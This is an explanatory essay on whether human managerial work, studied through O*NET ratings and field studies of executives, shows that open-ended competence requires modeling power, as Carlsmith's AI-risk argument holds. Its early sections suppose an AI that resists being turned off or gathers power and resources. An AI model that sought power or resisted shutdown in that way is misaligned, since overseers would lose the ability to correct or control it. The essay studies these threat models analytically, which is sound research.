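# What human occupations show about whether open-ended competence requires modeling power

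## What strategic awareness is, and how human jobs could bear on it

In AI safety, strategic awareness is the ability to plan with a fairly accurate model of the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defined the term as part of an argument that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. As a step in that argument, Carlsmith thinks that tasks such as running a company, leading scientific research or winning an election either need strategic awareness or go considerably better with it. Systems that could do these tasks would be very useful. If so, developers who set out to build useful systems would also build systems that understand power, whether they meant to or not.

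Chief executives, campaign managers and principal investigators (scientists who lead a research group and answer for its funding and results) all do open-ended tasks, meaning that nobody lays down the steps and resources in advance and the outcome depends on other people's choices. Researchers have followed such people through their working days and asked them what their jobs involve. The findings bear on how far the work requires modeling power, which means representing who controls resources and decisions, and how that would change if one acted. Carlsmith warns against inferring what AI needs from how humans work, but the findings can at least show whether people need to model power to do open-ended tasks well.

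### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, which means that this model is broad and informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and maintaining different forms of power over people and the real-world environment. By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he gives examples including freedom, resources, survival, protection from modification, self-improvement,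 security and social influence.

He offers two questions as a rough test: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware system must be able to answer both about as well as a human could, and it must plan using the same model of the world that it uses to answer them. A language model that could describe a palace coup in detail but never used that knowledge to plan would not qualify.

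AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. Carlsmith, who says he had not investigated how self-driving cars work, understood them in 2021 to combine route planning on a thin map of the world with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. Neither component could answer the two questions. Driving among unpredictable strangers and beating a Go champion are both hard, but machines can do both without representing power, so a job's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it requires strategic awareness.

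Other writers have used related concepts. Carlsmith points to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It concerns an AI that understands that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers are agents it can model, and that the complicated world around it can matter to its goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premise with the narrower concept of "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Human jobs provide no evidence about that narrower ability, because every worker knows that he or she is a person with a job, but they can provide some about the rest of Carlsmith's idea, which concerns other agents and the means of influencing them.

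Even there, his threshold creates a difficulty because he set it at ordinary human ability. Nearly any adult can answer the human versions of his questions: what would happen if I had twice the budget, and what would happen if I tried to stop the board from dismissing me? So almost no workers lack a model of power entirely, but they differ in how detailed and accurate their model is, and in how much of their planning depends on it.

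### Why he expects it in useful systems

Carlsmith's main argument starts from planning. Creating and selling a profitable product, running a successful experiment and winning a political contest all take place in complex, novel environments that allow little trial and error. An agent in such an environment benefits from predicting the results of its actions and choosing accordingly. The same is true of many of the subtasks involved, such as gathering information, allocating resources and talking to stakeholders.

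Strategic awareness is relevant because these surroundings contain other agents. Carlsmith ties it to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other people and systems, and recognize the available routes to an objective. He reasons that because businesses, armies and political organizations want help with strategy, they will have incentives to build systems that can find and use the means of exercising real-world power.

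He does not think all useful work is like this. Translating languages and classifying proteins seem to need no strategic awareness, at least at 2021 performance levels, and he suggests that specialists, such as factory workers, may need less of it than generalists. He gives two other reasons to expect strategically aware planners. The most efficient way to automate many tasks may produce them, and they may appear as an unplanned byproduct of making systems more sophisticated. But he puts the most weight on usefulness, and writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that such systems have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

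### Three meanings of "requires"

Carlsmith writes that many tasks seem to "require or substantially benefit from" these abilities. "Require" is a stronger claim than "substantially benefit from", and people discussing jobs can easily mistake a third, weaker claim for either one.

Taken strictly, "requires" means that the job is impossible to do without modeling power. A single person who did the job superbly with no working idea of who controlled what would refute this claim, provided that they did the whole open-ended job, not only its technical core, and that nobody nearby supplied the understanding they lacked. Confirming cases could never prove the claim, because however many successful executives were politically alert, an oblivious one might also have managed.

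A more modest claim is that people do the job better when they model power. Comparing successful managers with unsuccessful ones cannot establish this, because managers also learn about power by succeeding and gaining access to more discussions. An employer could test the claim by randomly choosing half of its new managers and training them to work out who influences which decisions. If the trained managers then outperformed the others, that would be evidence that knowing more about power improves performance. It would not show how managers with no such knowledge would do, since the untrained ones understand something about power too. The result would also depend on how performance was measured, because promotions and supervisors' ratings may reward political ability directly, even where the company's products get no better. Carlsmith's usefulness argument requires only this modest claim,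 because a real advantage is enough to give developers an incentive to build systems that model power.

The weakest claim, and the only one that surveys and job descriptions can support, is that people who hold the job normally model power. If most executives report spending time building alliances, the habit goes with the job, but the reports don't explain why. The work may require it, boards may like to promote people who are good at politics, or anyone who spends twenty years in a large organization may pick it up. Carlsmith describes how AI systems could acquire strategic awareness that their tasks don't require. Developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their situation. That argument depends on how developers train AI, so a survey of human occupations adds little to it.

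### Knowing, using and wanting

Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness covers understanding power and planning around it, and he treats motives separately. A person can understand power without planning around it, or plan around it without wanting any. In the 2025 essay, he argues that an AI will seek power in the way he fears only if it can recognize paths to power, its search over possible plans includes plans that take those paths, and its motivations and incentives favor such a plan over the alternatives. His earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise distinguishes a system's capacity for planning from what it cares about and from the incentives it faces. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes a related distinction, treating awareness and the general habit of reasoning backward from goals to actions as separate thresholds, both of which a system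 must cross before its off switch becomes a problem.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference between having knowledge and using it in planning with an AI that manages an electrical grid. Its objectives are faulty, and it plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. Its model of the world is good enough to predict that more control would help, but it never considers plans for gaining that control. He thinks such a system is possible in principle but suspects it would be tricky to train, because its planning would have to consistently ignore something the system could notice.

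Philosophers disagree about whether agents who know that power is useful will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power being useful for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of his own goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Carlsmith had replied to a similar objection in 2021. Most people do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, he argued, because the expected return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. They disagree about how much restraint to expect when power is easy to get, but neither doubts that the people in these examples know what money can do. The evidence from occupations concerns that knowledge and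 how people use it.

Planning around power without wanting it is just as familiar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI that gathers resources and keeps its options open because this makes a supply chain run efficiently. It need not "want" power in a human sense. A laboratory head who befriends the dean to get a microscope is doing much the same.

These distinctions matter for a common kind of counterexample, the brilliant scientist or engineer whom colleagues call naive about power. They may mean that she does not know how decisions get made and who makes them, that she knows but leaves the knowledge out of her plans, or that she understands power but has no ambition to gain it. A researcher who never attends a committee meeting could be any of the three. If she does the whole job well without knowing how power works, she counts against the claim that the job requires such knowledge.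 If she knows but makes no use of it, she counts against the claim that the job requires planning with that knowledge, which is also part of Carlsmith's definition. If she only lacks ambition, she counts against neither claim, because she may still be steering her work carefully around ambitious people. Letters, funding negotiations and colleagues' testimony can sometimes distinguish these cases, but attendance records cannot.

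### Power in one organization and power in the world

Most evidence about jobs concerns power on a small scale, such as who approves the budget, whose objection can stop a project, and which colleague the director listens to. Carlsmith's definition also covers power on a much larger scale. His examples of what a strategically aware AI might try to control include money, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labor and social influence, and his examples of unwanted power-seeking include manipulating politics and weakening human institutions. A department head could have an excellent model of one company without understanding how power works outside it any better than the average newspaper reader.

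Skill at reasoning about a budget committee is weak evidence of skill at reasoning about a government, although both involve predicting what people with different interests will do. Wanting influence over a committee is even weaker evidence of wanting influence over a government. Thorstad illustrates the point about desire by observing that nearly everyone seeks a monthly wage, few people attempt a bank robbery, and hardly anybody pursues world domination, which most people would find unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

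A formal result suggests that power is hard to define on a small scale. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, with its final goals drawn at random, to test whether most such goals would make it rational to choose more power. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in this, but he also proves that no notion of power for which this holds can rank every set of options an agent might face. For example, an observer cannot say whether a larger budget or a seat on the hiring committee would give a manager more power without knowing what the manager is trying to do. Tarsney argues that power predicts behavior better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, a chance that laboratory heads and campaign managers do not have.

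### Who holds the model, and what is in it

A worker can also do an open-ended job well because somebody else understands power on his behalf. Carlsmith describes an AI version of this, in which a developer automates a chief executive's long-term planning. The developer might build separate systems to generate plans, predict how a plan would affect earnings, predict whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and divide it into tasks. Together these systems plan with strategic awareness to raise the company's earnings, though none of them needs to have that goal.

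Human organizations divide the work in similar ways. A physicist may have a department head who deals with the funding agency, and an inventor may have a business partner who reads the contracts. A physicist who does excellent physics while knowing nothing about funding would show that an individual can excel without modeling power. This would not show that the laboratory could do without it, because the department head may have been modeling power on the laboratory's behalf. For every occupation and every famous exception, we therefore need to ask whether the worker models power or someone around the worker does.

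Three things in the person's model are worth looking for in each case. The first is resources, including who controls money, staff and equipment, and what would change those people's minds. The second is organizational politics, the use of influence, alliances and control of information to affect decisions inside an organization. The third is rivals, such as competing firms, laboratories or candidates, and whether the person predicts their reactions before acting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports including resources and rivals. It distinguishes solving technical problems from acting where others respond, and describes the second as anticipating those responses, allocating resources and revising plans when the first attempt fails.

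People can be strong on one of these and weak on another. A principal investigator may know the habits of every grant panel in her field but ignore competing laboratories. Of the three, tracking rivals is the weakest evidence of strategic awareness on its own. AlphaGo anticipates its opponent's replies better than any human player, but it has no strategic awareness, because nothing in its model represents what either player could gain or lose away from the board.

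## What chief executives do, from task lists and direct observation

Researchers have studied chief executives, one of Carlsmith's main examples, in two ways. In job-task analysis, they describe a job's tasks, activities and skills, and usually ask people who do the job to rate them. In structured observation, they follow a worker and code each activity, contact and document as it occurs. Job-task analysis can draw on dozens of executives, but it records only their answers to set questions. Observers see far more of each executive's day but have followed only a few people at a time.

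### How O*NET collects its ratings

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is a national job-task analysis. It replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which trained analysts in field offices across the country observed and interviewed workers (Handel, 2016). O*NET relies mostly on questionnaires.

In O*NET (2023), people who hold a job rate its tasks, the knowledge it requires, 41 general work activities and 57 features of the working environment, while occupational analysts rate 35 skills and 52 abilities. O*NET finds job holders by sampling workplaces. Where that is impractical, it surveys occupation experts, who must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising the job, and have had some experience with it in the past six months.

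O*NET's two main scales are importance, from 1 to 5, and level, from 0 to 7. *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains that the O*NET website converts both to a 0 to 100 scale, and that a skill can be important in two jobs that demand very different amounts of it. O*NET's *Negotiation* places asking a manager for a different work schedule at level 28, agreeing a contract with a wholesaler at 57, and negotiating a treaty as an ambassador at 85.

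Each O*NET skill rating is the average of eight analysts' scores, so chief executives do not directly rate how important persuasion is in their own job. The National Academies warned in a review of O*NET that the scales for rating abilities cause problems for people who use the data, and analysts rate skills in much the same way as abilities.

Chief executives rate their own tasks for O*NET, and in one set of ratings, dated July 2014, between 18 and 86 job holders rated each task. Newer ratings may exist, because O*NET updates occupations in batches. Its August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*. O*NET's "chief executives" category also includes chief financial officers, chief information officers and executive vice presidents, and it covers people who run public bodies as well as companies.

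### What is on the list of tasks

In April 2025, the O*NET entry for chief executives listed 31 tasks, many of which concern resources. Chief executives direct the organization's finances, prepare budgets for approval, appoint department heads, and negotiate or approve contracts with suppliers and government agencies. In the 2014 ratings, directing finances had the highest importance, at 4.54 out of 5, followed by appointing department heads and delegating to them, at 4.48. The samples are too small to make the difference between these two meaningful, but both rated well above organizing promotional campaigns, at 3.11.

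Other tasks involve people with power over the executive. Chief executives confer with board members, serve on or preside over boards, act as go-betweens for shareholders and outside organizations, and present policies and budgets to legislative committees. The 2014 respondents rated serving on boards at 3.96 and dealing with shareholders at 3.56. The 23 who rated presentations to legislative committees put them at 3.93.

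None of the 31 tasks mentions competitors, forming an alliance inside the organization, defeating a colleague's proposal or staying in the board's favor. Yet respondents' answers about the occupation's working conditions suggest that competition and conflict are common. A third described their work as "extremely competitive", and 43 percent reported conflict situations at least once a week, though not every day.

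Part of the explanation is how researchers compile task lists. *Performing a Job Analysis*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes the usual method. People who know the job write statements of what workers do. Job holders then mark the statements that apply to them and rate each one for qualities such as frequency and importance. They can rate only the statements on the list, and a statement of what people do can leave out most of what they need to know to do it.

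For example, one of the 31 tasks is to direct or coordinate activities concerned with "production, pricing, sales, or distribution of products", which the 2014 respondents rated at 4.25. An executive who sets prices will usually want to know what competitors charge and whether they would match a cut, but the task would be worded the same way for an executive whose company had no competitors. Similarly, two executives can both confer with board members to resolve problems even if only one knows which directors vote together and which one the chairman trusts.

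What managers report can also differ from what they do. *A Day in the Life of a Chief Executive* (McCann, 1997) quotes 1993 work on New Zealand managers by Campbell-Hunt and colleagues, who noted that many studies find a gap between what managers endorse and what they make sure happens. Executives may also find it easier to tell a government survey that they coordinate departments than that they outmaneuver department heads.

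A task list can also make executives look more knowledgeable than they are. O*NET defines the job as directing operations "with the help of subordinate executives and staff managers". A chief executive who approves a contract may be relying on a lawyer's view of the supplier, and one who appoints a department head may be accepting somebody else's recommendation. We can tell from the entry that the executive handles these decisions, but not whether the executive or an adviser understands who stands to gain or lose from them.

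### Ratings for negotiation, persuasion and resources

The skill ratings come closer to showing what an executive has to understand. O*NET lists 24 skills for chief executives in order of importance, and the table below gives its rankings and shortened definitions for the skills most relevant to modeling power. The scores are from Resumeship, a résumé website with a copy of the ratings.

| Skill | What it means in O*NET | Rank among 24 skills | Importance (0–100) |
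|---|---|---|---|
| Management of financial resources | Deciding how to spend money to get the work done, and accounting for it | 5 | 81 |
| Management of personnel resources | Motivating and directing people, and finding the best people for the job | 6 | 81 |
| Negotiation | Bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences | 9 | 78 |
| Social perceptiveness | Noticing how others react and understanding why | 11 | 78 |
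| Management of material resources | Obtaining equipment and materials and seeing that people use them properly | 15 | 75 |
| Persuasion | Getting others to change their minds or behavior | 17 | 75 |

The differences between these scores are tiny. If one of the eight analysts had rated a skill one point higher on the five-point scale, its score out of 100 would have risen by about three. Managing money therefore leads persuasion by as much as two analysts could add by each raising their rating one point. The analysts considered all six skills important, and we can learn very little from their order.

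Negotiation matters more in chief executives' work than in most occupations. Singulariki's *Negotiation*, which summarizes O*NET data, reports that it has an importance of 3 or more out of 5 in 257 of 894 occupations, or 29 percent. The chief executives' score is equivalent to about 4.1. Canada's official ratings are less useful because Job Bank's *Competencies CEO (chief Executive Officer)* gives chief executives in business services the highest level for reading and writing as well as for the management of personnel and materials.

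O*NET defines negotiation as reconciling people and social perceptiveness as understanding their reactions. A good nurse or hotel receptionist needs social perceptiveness every day and can use it without knowing who controls the budget. Managing financial resources covers deciding how to spend money and accounting for it, but not how the executive came to have the money or who could take it away. An executive who understands people and money very well could therefore score high on all six skills with only a rough idea of how control over either might change.

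Job holders' ratings of work activities give a somewhat different picture. Of the 33 activities in O*NET's list for chief executives, resolving conflicts and negotiating ranks 13th, monitoring and controlling resources 23rd, and selling to or influencing others 29th. Since chief executives' most important task is directing the finances, the low rank for monitoring and controlling resources probably means that they decide where the money goes and leave others to keep track of the spending.

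Managers closer to the work may keep track of it themselves. *Natural Sciences Managers*, an online profile of people who manage scientific work, scores monitoring and controlling resources at 73.25, slightly above thinking creatively at 71.75. For chief executives, thinking creatively ranks eight places above monitoring and controlling resources. A low rank for "controlling resources" can therefore reflect how much an executive delegates, so it is poor evidence that the executive does not know who controls what.

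### What observers saw executives do

For his doctoral thesis, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg spent a week observing each of five chief executives. McCann recounts that other researchers at the time relied on surveys and diaries. Mintzberg published the results in a 1971 article, *Managerial Work*, and then in a book, *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

Some of Mintzberg's findings describe directly observable behavior. The executives worked at an unrelenting pace, moved quickly between short activities, and got much of their information by talking. Mintzberg also thought that managers come to prefer current, specific information. That takes a little interpretation, since a person who spends all day dealing with urgent matters may not have chosen to.

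Mintzberg's best-known result, a list of ten managerial roles, takes much more judgment from the observer than a record of activities does. Three roles are interpersonal (figurehead, leader and liaison), three concern information (monitor, disseminator and spokesperson), and four concern decisions (entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource allocator and negotiator). Mintzberg defined the roles by the purpose of the manager's activity, and he conceded, in a remark that McCann quotes, that a role is "at best" a "fuzzy concept". An observer can time a telephone call and write down who was on the line, but has to judge what the executive had in mind to decide whether the call was made to gather news, keep up a useful friendship or settle a dispute over money.

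The role of resource allocator matters most for the question of power. Mintzberg placed the manager at the center of the system through which an organization decides who gets what. His study is good evidence that the five executives made or took part in such decisions, but weaker evidence about how they reached them. According to *Managerial Work*, most of a manager's information is never written down, so outsiders have trouble getting it. If an executive knew which vice president would fight a budget cut, the observer would find out only if the executive said so or visibly acted on it.

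Kurke and Aldrich repeated the study in *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983). They observed four top managers for a week each, added unstructured interviews, and found support for Mintzberg's account on every important point. Their result makes it less likely that his five executives were unusual, although the two studies together covered only nine people. But Kurke and Aldrich applied Mintzberg's role scheme, and a team using the same scheme will tend to describe executives in the same terms. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about the pace and variety of the work than about what the managers were thinking.

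McCann followed six heads of New Zealand government agencies in much the same way. They spent more than 65 percent of the day in meetings and never finished a task without an interruption. They also never gave a direct order, even though they had more formal authority than anyone else in their organizations. There are two explanations consistent with this observation. They may have known that they needed other people's willing cooperation. Or senior public servants in New Zealand may simply be polite, and a chief executive's suggestion may have the force of an order anyway.

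McCann also reports that the six spent more time on leadership than on any other role, largely urging staff to do more with less, and spent some time dealing with trouble involving other agencies or the media. She concluded that they appeared to react to outside events and to stakeholders (people with an interest in the agency's work). Someone who reacts to stakeholders has to know who they are, but doesn't need to plan several moves ahead. She also added an eleventh role to Mintzberg's list, the manager of risk.

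John Kotter's research on general managers, published in 1982, got closer to their plans because he talked to them. According to McCann's summary, Kotter found through surveys and conversations that these managers created agendas for their areas of responsibility gradually and mostly informally, using many subtle methods. An agenda in this sense is a set of intentions, which an observer timing the managers' activities would probably miss. However, people describe their own plans after the fact and may make them sound more deliberate than they were.

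### Episodes that reveal a model of power

Mintzberg later studied a wider range of managers for his book *Managing*, which he finished in 2009. He spent a day with each of 29 people in business, government, health care and charities, interviewed them, and reviewed their diaries for a week or a month. He wrote down what happened on each day and then interpreted it. He thought it was easy to find out what managers do, but hard to make sense of it.

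One of the 29 was Alan Whelan, a sales manager at the British telecommunications company BT. On the day Mintzberg watched him, Whelan was trying to win over a BT executive who was reluctant to sign off on his biggest contract. Mintzberg uses the episode to mock the 1916 formula that managers plan, organize, command, coordinate and control. The episode is also a clear case of organizational politics, because Whelan's behavior makes little sense unless he knew whose approval he needed and thought he could change that person's mind. In O*NET's terms, he would only have been negotiating or approving a contract.

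Norman Inkster, head of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, spent part of his day watching clips from the previous night's television news. He did this to head off embarrassing questions to his minister in Parliament, a purpose that a log of his activities would not have shown. To see the point of this, he had to predict that a news item might lead to a question, that the question might embarrass the minister, and that the embarrassment would matter to the police. Few of the observed episodes show a manager thinking about people with power over his organization as clearly as this one does.

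Mintzberg found that managers at Greenpeace had to attend as much to keeping their own organization going as to the environment. He also described political pressure on the managers of Canada's national parks, one of whom, Gordon Irwin, was worried about the environmental effects of a larger parking lot at a ski hill. Irwin's job was at the bottom of the management hierarchy and Whelan's was in the middle, so chief executives are evidently not the only managers who deal with people who have competing interests.

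Mintzberg chose some of these episodes to show readers that managing is not what they expect, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. Few researchers have looked into this either. One of his students searched leading academic journals from 1995 to 2004 for articles that mentioned managers, and judged that only 27 of 669 were about the nature of managerial work.

### How strong the evidence is

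The evidence is strongest for resources. Executives rate directing the finances as their most important task, and an observer who did not rely on questionnaires also found that they play a central role in deciding how resources are allocated. A person can hardly move money between departments without some idea of how much there is, who has it now and what each department would do with more. Staff can supply the figures, but an executive who actually makes the decision still needs some understanding of these things.

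The evidence on who controls those resources is good for formal authority and patchy for everything else. Anyone who prepares a budget for approval knows that someone else must approve it, and the organization chart usually shows who, but it leaves out informal influence. Whelan and Inkster show that some managers think about how particular people will react. But Inkster was trying to protect his minister and Whelan wanted a signature. Neither was trying to change who controlled what, at least in the episodes Mintzberg describes.

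Carlsmith's definition also requires reasonable accuracy, and direct observation of executives provides little evidence about that. To test it, a researcher would need to record whom an executive expected to support or oppose a decision, then compare the list with what those people did. Counting meetings and sorting them into roles doesn't test accuracy, because an executive who badly misjudged the board would still fill the day with meetings, calls and negotiations.

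This evidence supports the weakest of the three claims about what a job requires, that people who hold it normally model power to some degree. It does not establish that modeling power makes them better at the job, because none of these researchers compared executives who understood power well with executives who understood it badly. There is even less evidence about competitors. O*NET's tasks do not mention them, and none of Mintzberg's ten roles is specifically about them. But an executive who spent a morning working out how a competitor would respond to a price cut might appear in O*NET as directing pricing and in Mintzberg's scheme as an entrepreneur, so these omissions are poor evidence that executives ignore competitors.

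## How far executives track internal politics and rivals, and what it gains them

In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), David Krackhardt tested how accurately the roughly three dozen employees of a small entrepreneurial firm understood the networks around them. Other researchers have examined whether training in office networks helps executives' careers, and whether managers who anticipate their rivals run more successful companies. Unlike task lists and diaries, these studies provide some evidence on whether modeling power makes people better at their jobs.

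### Knowing who relies on whom

Krackhardt asked each employee of a firm to map its advice and friendship networks, reporting both their own ties and those they believed existed among everyone else. He counted a tie as real if both people confirmed it, for example if Ann said she went to Bob for advice and Bob said that she came to him. He then scored each map by how closely it matched the real ties, so employees lost accuracy by missing a real tie or imagining a false one.

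Employees also rated each other's power. Those who perceived the advice network more accurately were rated more powerful, even after Krackhardt controlled for their formal rank and their own positions in the networks. Accuracy about friendships had no such connection with power.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that people seek advice about decisions they make at work. If the finance manager never approves a purchase without asking a particular engineer, someone who knows this can persuade the engineer first. Knowing that the two play tennis together is less useful, because their friendship may not affect the purchase. But the firm was so small that Krackhardt could easily have missed a modest benefit from understanding friendships.

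Krackhardt's result shows that people in the same small firm differ in how well they understand who relies on whom, and that rank does not fully explain the connection between this knowledge and power. The knowledge may also be a result of power, because people bring their problems to powerful colleagues, who then learn who has been talking to whom. The result does not show that employees with more accurate knowledge did better work, because Krackhardt measured reputation.

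### Teaching executives about networks

The sociologist Ronald Burt and Don Ronchi tried to improve this kind of knowledge. Connective Associates' *Teaching executives to see social capital, by Ron Burt and Don Ronchi* (2006), a blog post about their work, describes a two-week business course on networks. A "structural hole", one of the main ideas in this field, is a gap between people who have no contact with each other. Someone who knows people on both sides can carry information across it.

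People are not naturally good at noticing these gaps. Janicik and Larrick found, according to a summary by Connective Associates, that people expect their friends to know each other and have trouble remembering which ones do not. The skill seems easy to teach, since just listening to a conversation about structural holes could improve people's ability to recognize them by 25 percent.

Burt and Ronchi (2007) compared executives who had taken the course with untrained colleagues whom they considered equally able. The trained executives were 36 to 42 percent more likely to receive a top performance evaluation, 43 to 72 percent more likely to be promoted, and 42 to 74 percent more likely to stay with the company. Executives who attended but participated little did no better than the untrained group.

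These effects are large, and the study resembles the randomized training test that would best support the modest reading of "requires". Burt and Ronchi called it a field experiment, but their argument relies on the two groups being alike rather than on random assignment. Companies tend to send people on expensive courses when they already expect them to be promoted. Burt and Ronchi could match executives on past performance, but not on everything a boss might have noticed. The comparison between active and quiet participants has the same weakness, since people who speak up on a course may also be more likely to push for promotion.

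Even with perfectly random assignment, the study would have had two problems. Executives met each other on the two-week course, so they may have benefited from new contacts rather than from a better understanding of networks. The study also measured success by the company's own decisions about each executive, which may reward political ability directly. It is therefore stronger evidence that understanding networks helps executives' careers than that it helps them do their jobs.

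### Politics in eight computer firms

*Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (1988) seems to suggest the opposite, because it linked politics to poor company performance. In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois studied eight microcomputer firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, each with 50 to 500 employees. They interviewed every member of each top management team, gave them questionnaires about influence, conflict and alliances, and reconstructed how each firm had made one major decision.

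Eisenhardt and Bourgeois defined politics as observable but often covert actions that executives take to increase their power over a decision, such as lobbying in private, forming coalitions behind the scenes, withholding information and controlling the agenda. They did not count open argument, however fierce. Executives at a firm called Forefront in the study described their arguments as heated and sometimes insulting, but the researchers still classed the firm as having little politics because the executives argued in front of everyone.

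Firms were more political where the chief executive dominated. In the four most political firms, the chief executive scored 2.3 to 3.8 points higher than the next most powerful person on a ten-point scale of influence. In the other four, the gap was 0.3 to 1.3 points. At First, one of the political firms, three vice presidents regularly met without the chairman in what they called "outlaw staff meetings". Vice presidents also lobbied the president, who ranked between them and the chairman, and one brought in outside consultants to make the vice presidents' view look respectable.

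Eisenhardt and Bourgeois argue that politics harms firms by taking up time and restricting the flow of information. They studied only eight firms, so they could not rule out other explanations. A domineering chief executive might both provoke politics and make bad decisions, and a company in trouble gives its executives more to fight about. At least one of the secret meetings, though, improved the flow of information. At a firm called Alpha, the president gave out information piecemeal, so the vice presidents met without him to pool what they knew. They then gave him a list of what they needed, which led to regular staff meetings.

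Even if politics does harm companies, executives could still benefit from understanding it, because they can model power without playing politics. The vice president of engineering at a firm called Zap wanted the company to sell shares to the public, but the president chose an alliance with another firm. The vice president did not lobby against this, explaining that people already knew his position and that lobbying was a poor use of time. To conclude that, he needed some idea of who would decide, what that person had already heard, and how little private pressure would achieve. A vice president at Forefront also described how influence worked in his firm, explaining that colleagues changed their minds when someone gave them good reasons in a meeting.

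People can also play politics without much of a model of power. Executives in the political firms usually formed stable coalitions with one or two others, often people of a similar age or with offices nearby. They approached the same allies whatever the issue, and when those allies disagreed with them, they generally did not look for more sympathetic colleagues. An executive who was working out who could help with each decision would have looked elsewhere. We therefore cannot judge how well executives understand power by counting their political maneuvers. Unlike Krackhardt, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois did not compare each executive's picture of the firm with the facts, so we can learn little from their study about whether the executives with the best understanding performed better.

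### Chief executives and their boards

The board of directors has the most obvious power over most chief executives, because it can dismiss them, but boards are mostly in the background in Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's account. At Alpha, all the executives agreed that a board meeting had prompted the decision to develop a new product. The president then made the decision alone, against everyone's objections. He may have been responding to what the directors wanted, but we would need to know what was said at the meeting to be sure.

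James Westphal studied relations with directors more directly in *Board Games* (1998), by surveying chief executives and board members. Chief executives made more effort to flatter and persuade their directors when boards had become more independent of management, for example because fewer directors owed their positions to the chief executive. Where they did so, the board's independence had less effect on the company's strategy and the chief executive's pay.

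This is some of the best evidence that chief executives model power in the full sense. They seem to have noticed that control over their position was changing and adjusted how they treated the people gaining it. A less calculating explanation is that anyone becomes more polite and explains more when strangers replace friends on a board, though politeness alone would not obviously protect a chief executive's pay.

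Westphal's results show gains for the chief executive, but the company may gain nothing. Shareholders often want independent directors so that someone will resist the chief executive on issues such as pay. Surveys of sitting chief executives also leave out those whom boards have dismissed, so they may make chief executives as a group look better at handling directors than they are. If those who misjudge their boards tend to lose their jobs, understanding the board helps a chief executive keep the job, whether or not it helps them run the company.

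### How often managers predict a rival's reaction

Executives also face competitors, who have no authority over them but can ruin their plans. Strategic competitive reasoning means predicting, before making a move, how a rival will react to it. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) distinguishes this from studying what a rival has done and from predicting what a rival will do regardless of that move. For example, a manager reasons strategically when she works out that a competitor would match a price cut, but not when she only predicts that the competitor is about to launch a cheaper phone.

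In the first study, business students interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price or introduced a new product. The students asked what the managers had considered before deciding, and what they would ask themselves before a similar move today. In the second study, 47 executives on a university program listed the factors they would consider in three decisions in Markstrat3, a business simulation. Neither set of questions mentioned competitors. The table shows the percentage of managers who brought them up.

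| Decision | Any mention of competitors | Only their past or current behavior | Future actions, but not reactions | Reactions to the manager's own move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product, as remembered | 66 | 57 | 7 | 2 |
| Price change, as remembered | 74 | 58 | 11 | 5 |
| New product, if deciding today | 55 | 48 | 2 | 5 |
| Price change, if deciding today | 62 | 33 | 11 | 18 |
| Choice of market, in the simulation | 81 | 56 | 21 | 4 |
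| More advertising, in the simulation | 75 | 54 | 21 | 0 |
| Price cut, in the simulation | 95 | 55 | 23 | 17 |

Most managers thought about competitors, but very few mentioned how competitors might react. Of the 57 who described a past price change, only about three said they had considered this. Across both studies, 6 percent did, while 89 percent mentioned internal matters such as costs and capacity, and 82 percent mentioned customers.

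These managers faced competition. In the first study they named an average of more than three serious competitors, and 44 percent said that firms in their market reacted swiftly. In the simulation, rivals' choices affected the executives' results. Most of the managers in the first study also worked for successful companies, with 79 percent describing their firms as market leaders or major players.

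The method probably underestimates how often managers think about reactions. Someone who lists the main considerations in a decision may leave out one that seems obvious, or that came to mind briefly and made no difference. The managers mentioned reactions to price changes more often when they imagined deciding again than when they remembered the original decision. Several regretted not having considered them the first time, which suggests that some really had ignored their rivals' reactions. Still, managers may describe future decisions as more careful than they will turn out to be.

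In a third study, Montgomery and colleagues showed the combined results to 96 experienced managers, including specialists in gathering information about competitors. Most found the results believable. In explaining them, 90 percent said internal factors mattered more, 81 percent pointed to company culture, and 58 percent said nobody could resolve the uncertainty about competitors. Those who pointed to culture described a focus on short-term returns, a preference for things managers can control, and the need to justify decisions to colleagues, which is easier with a cost estimate than with a guess about what a competitor is thinking.

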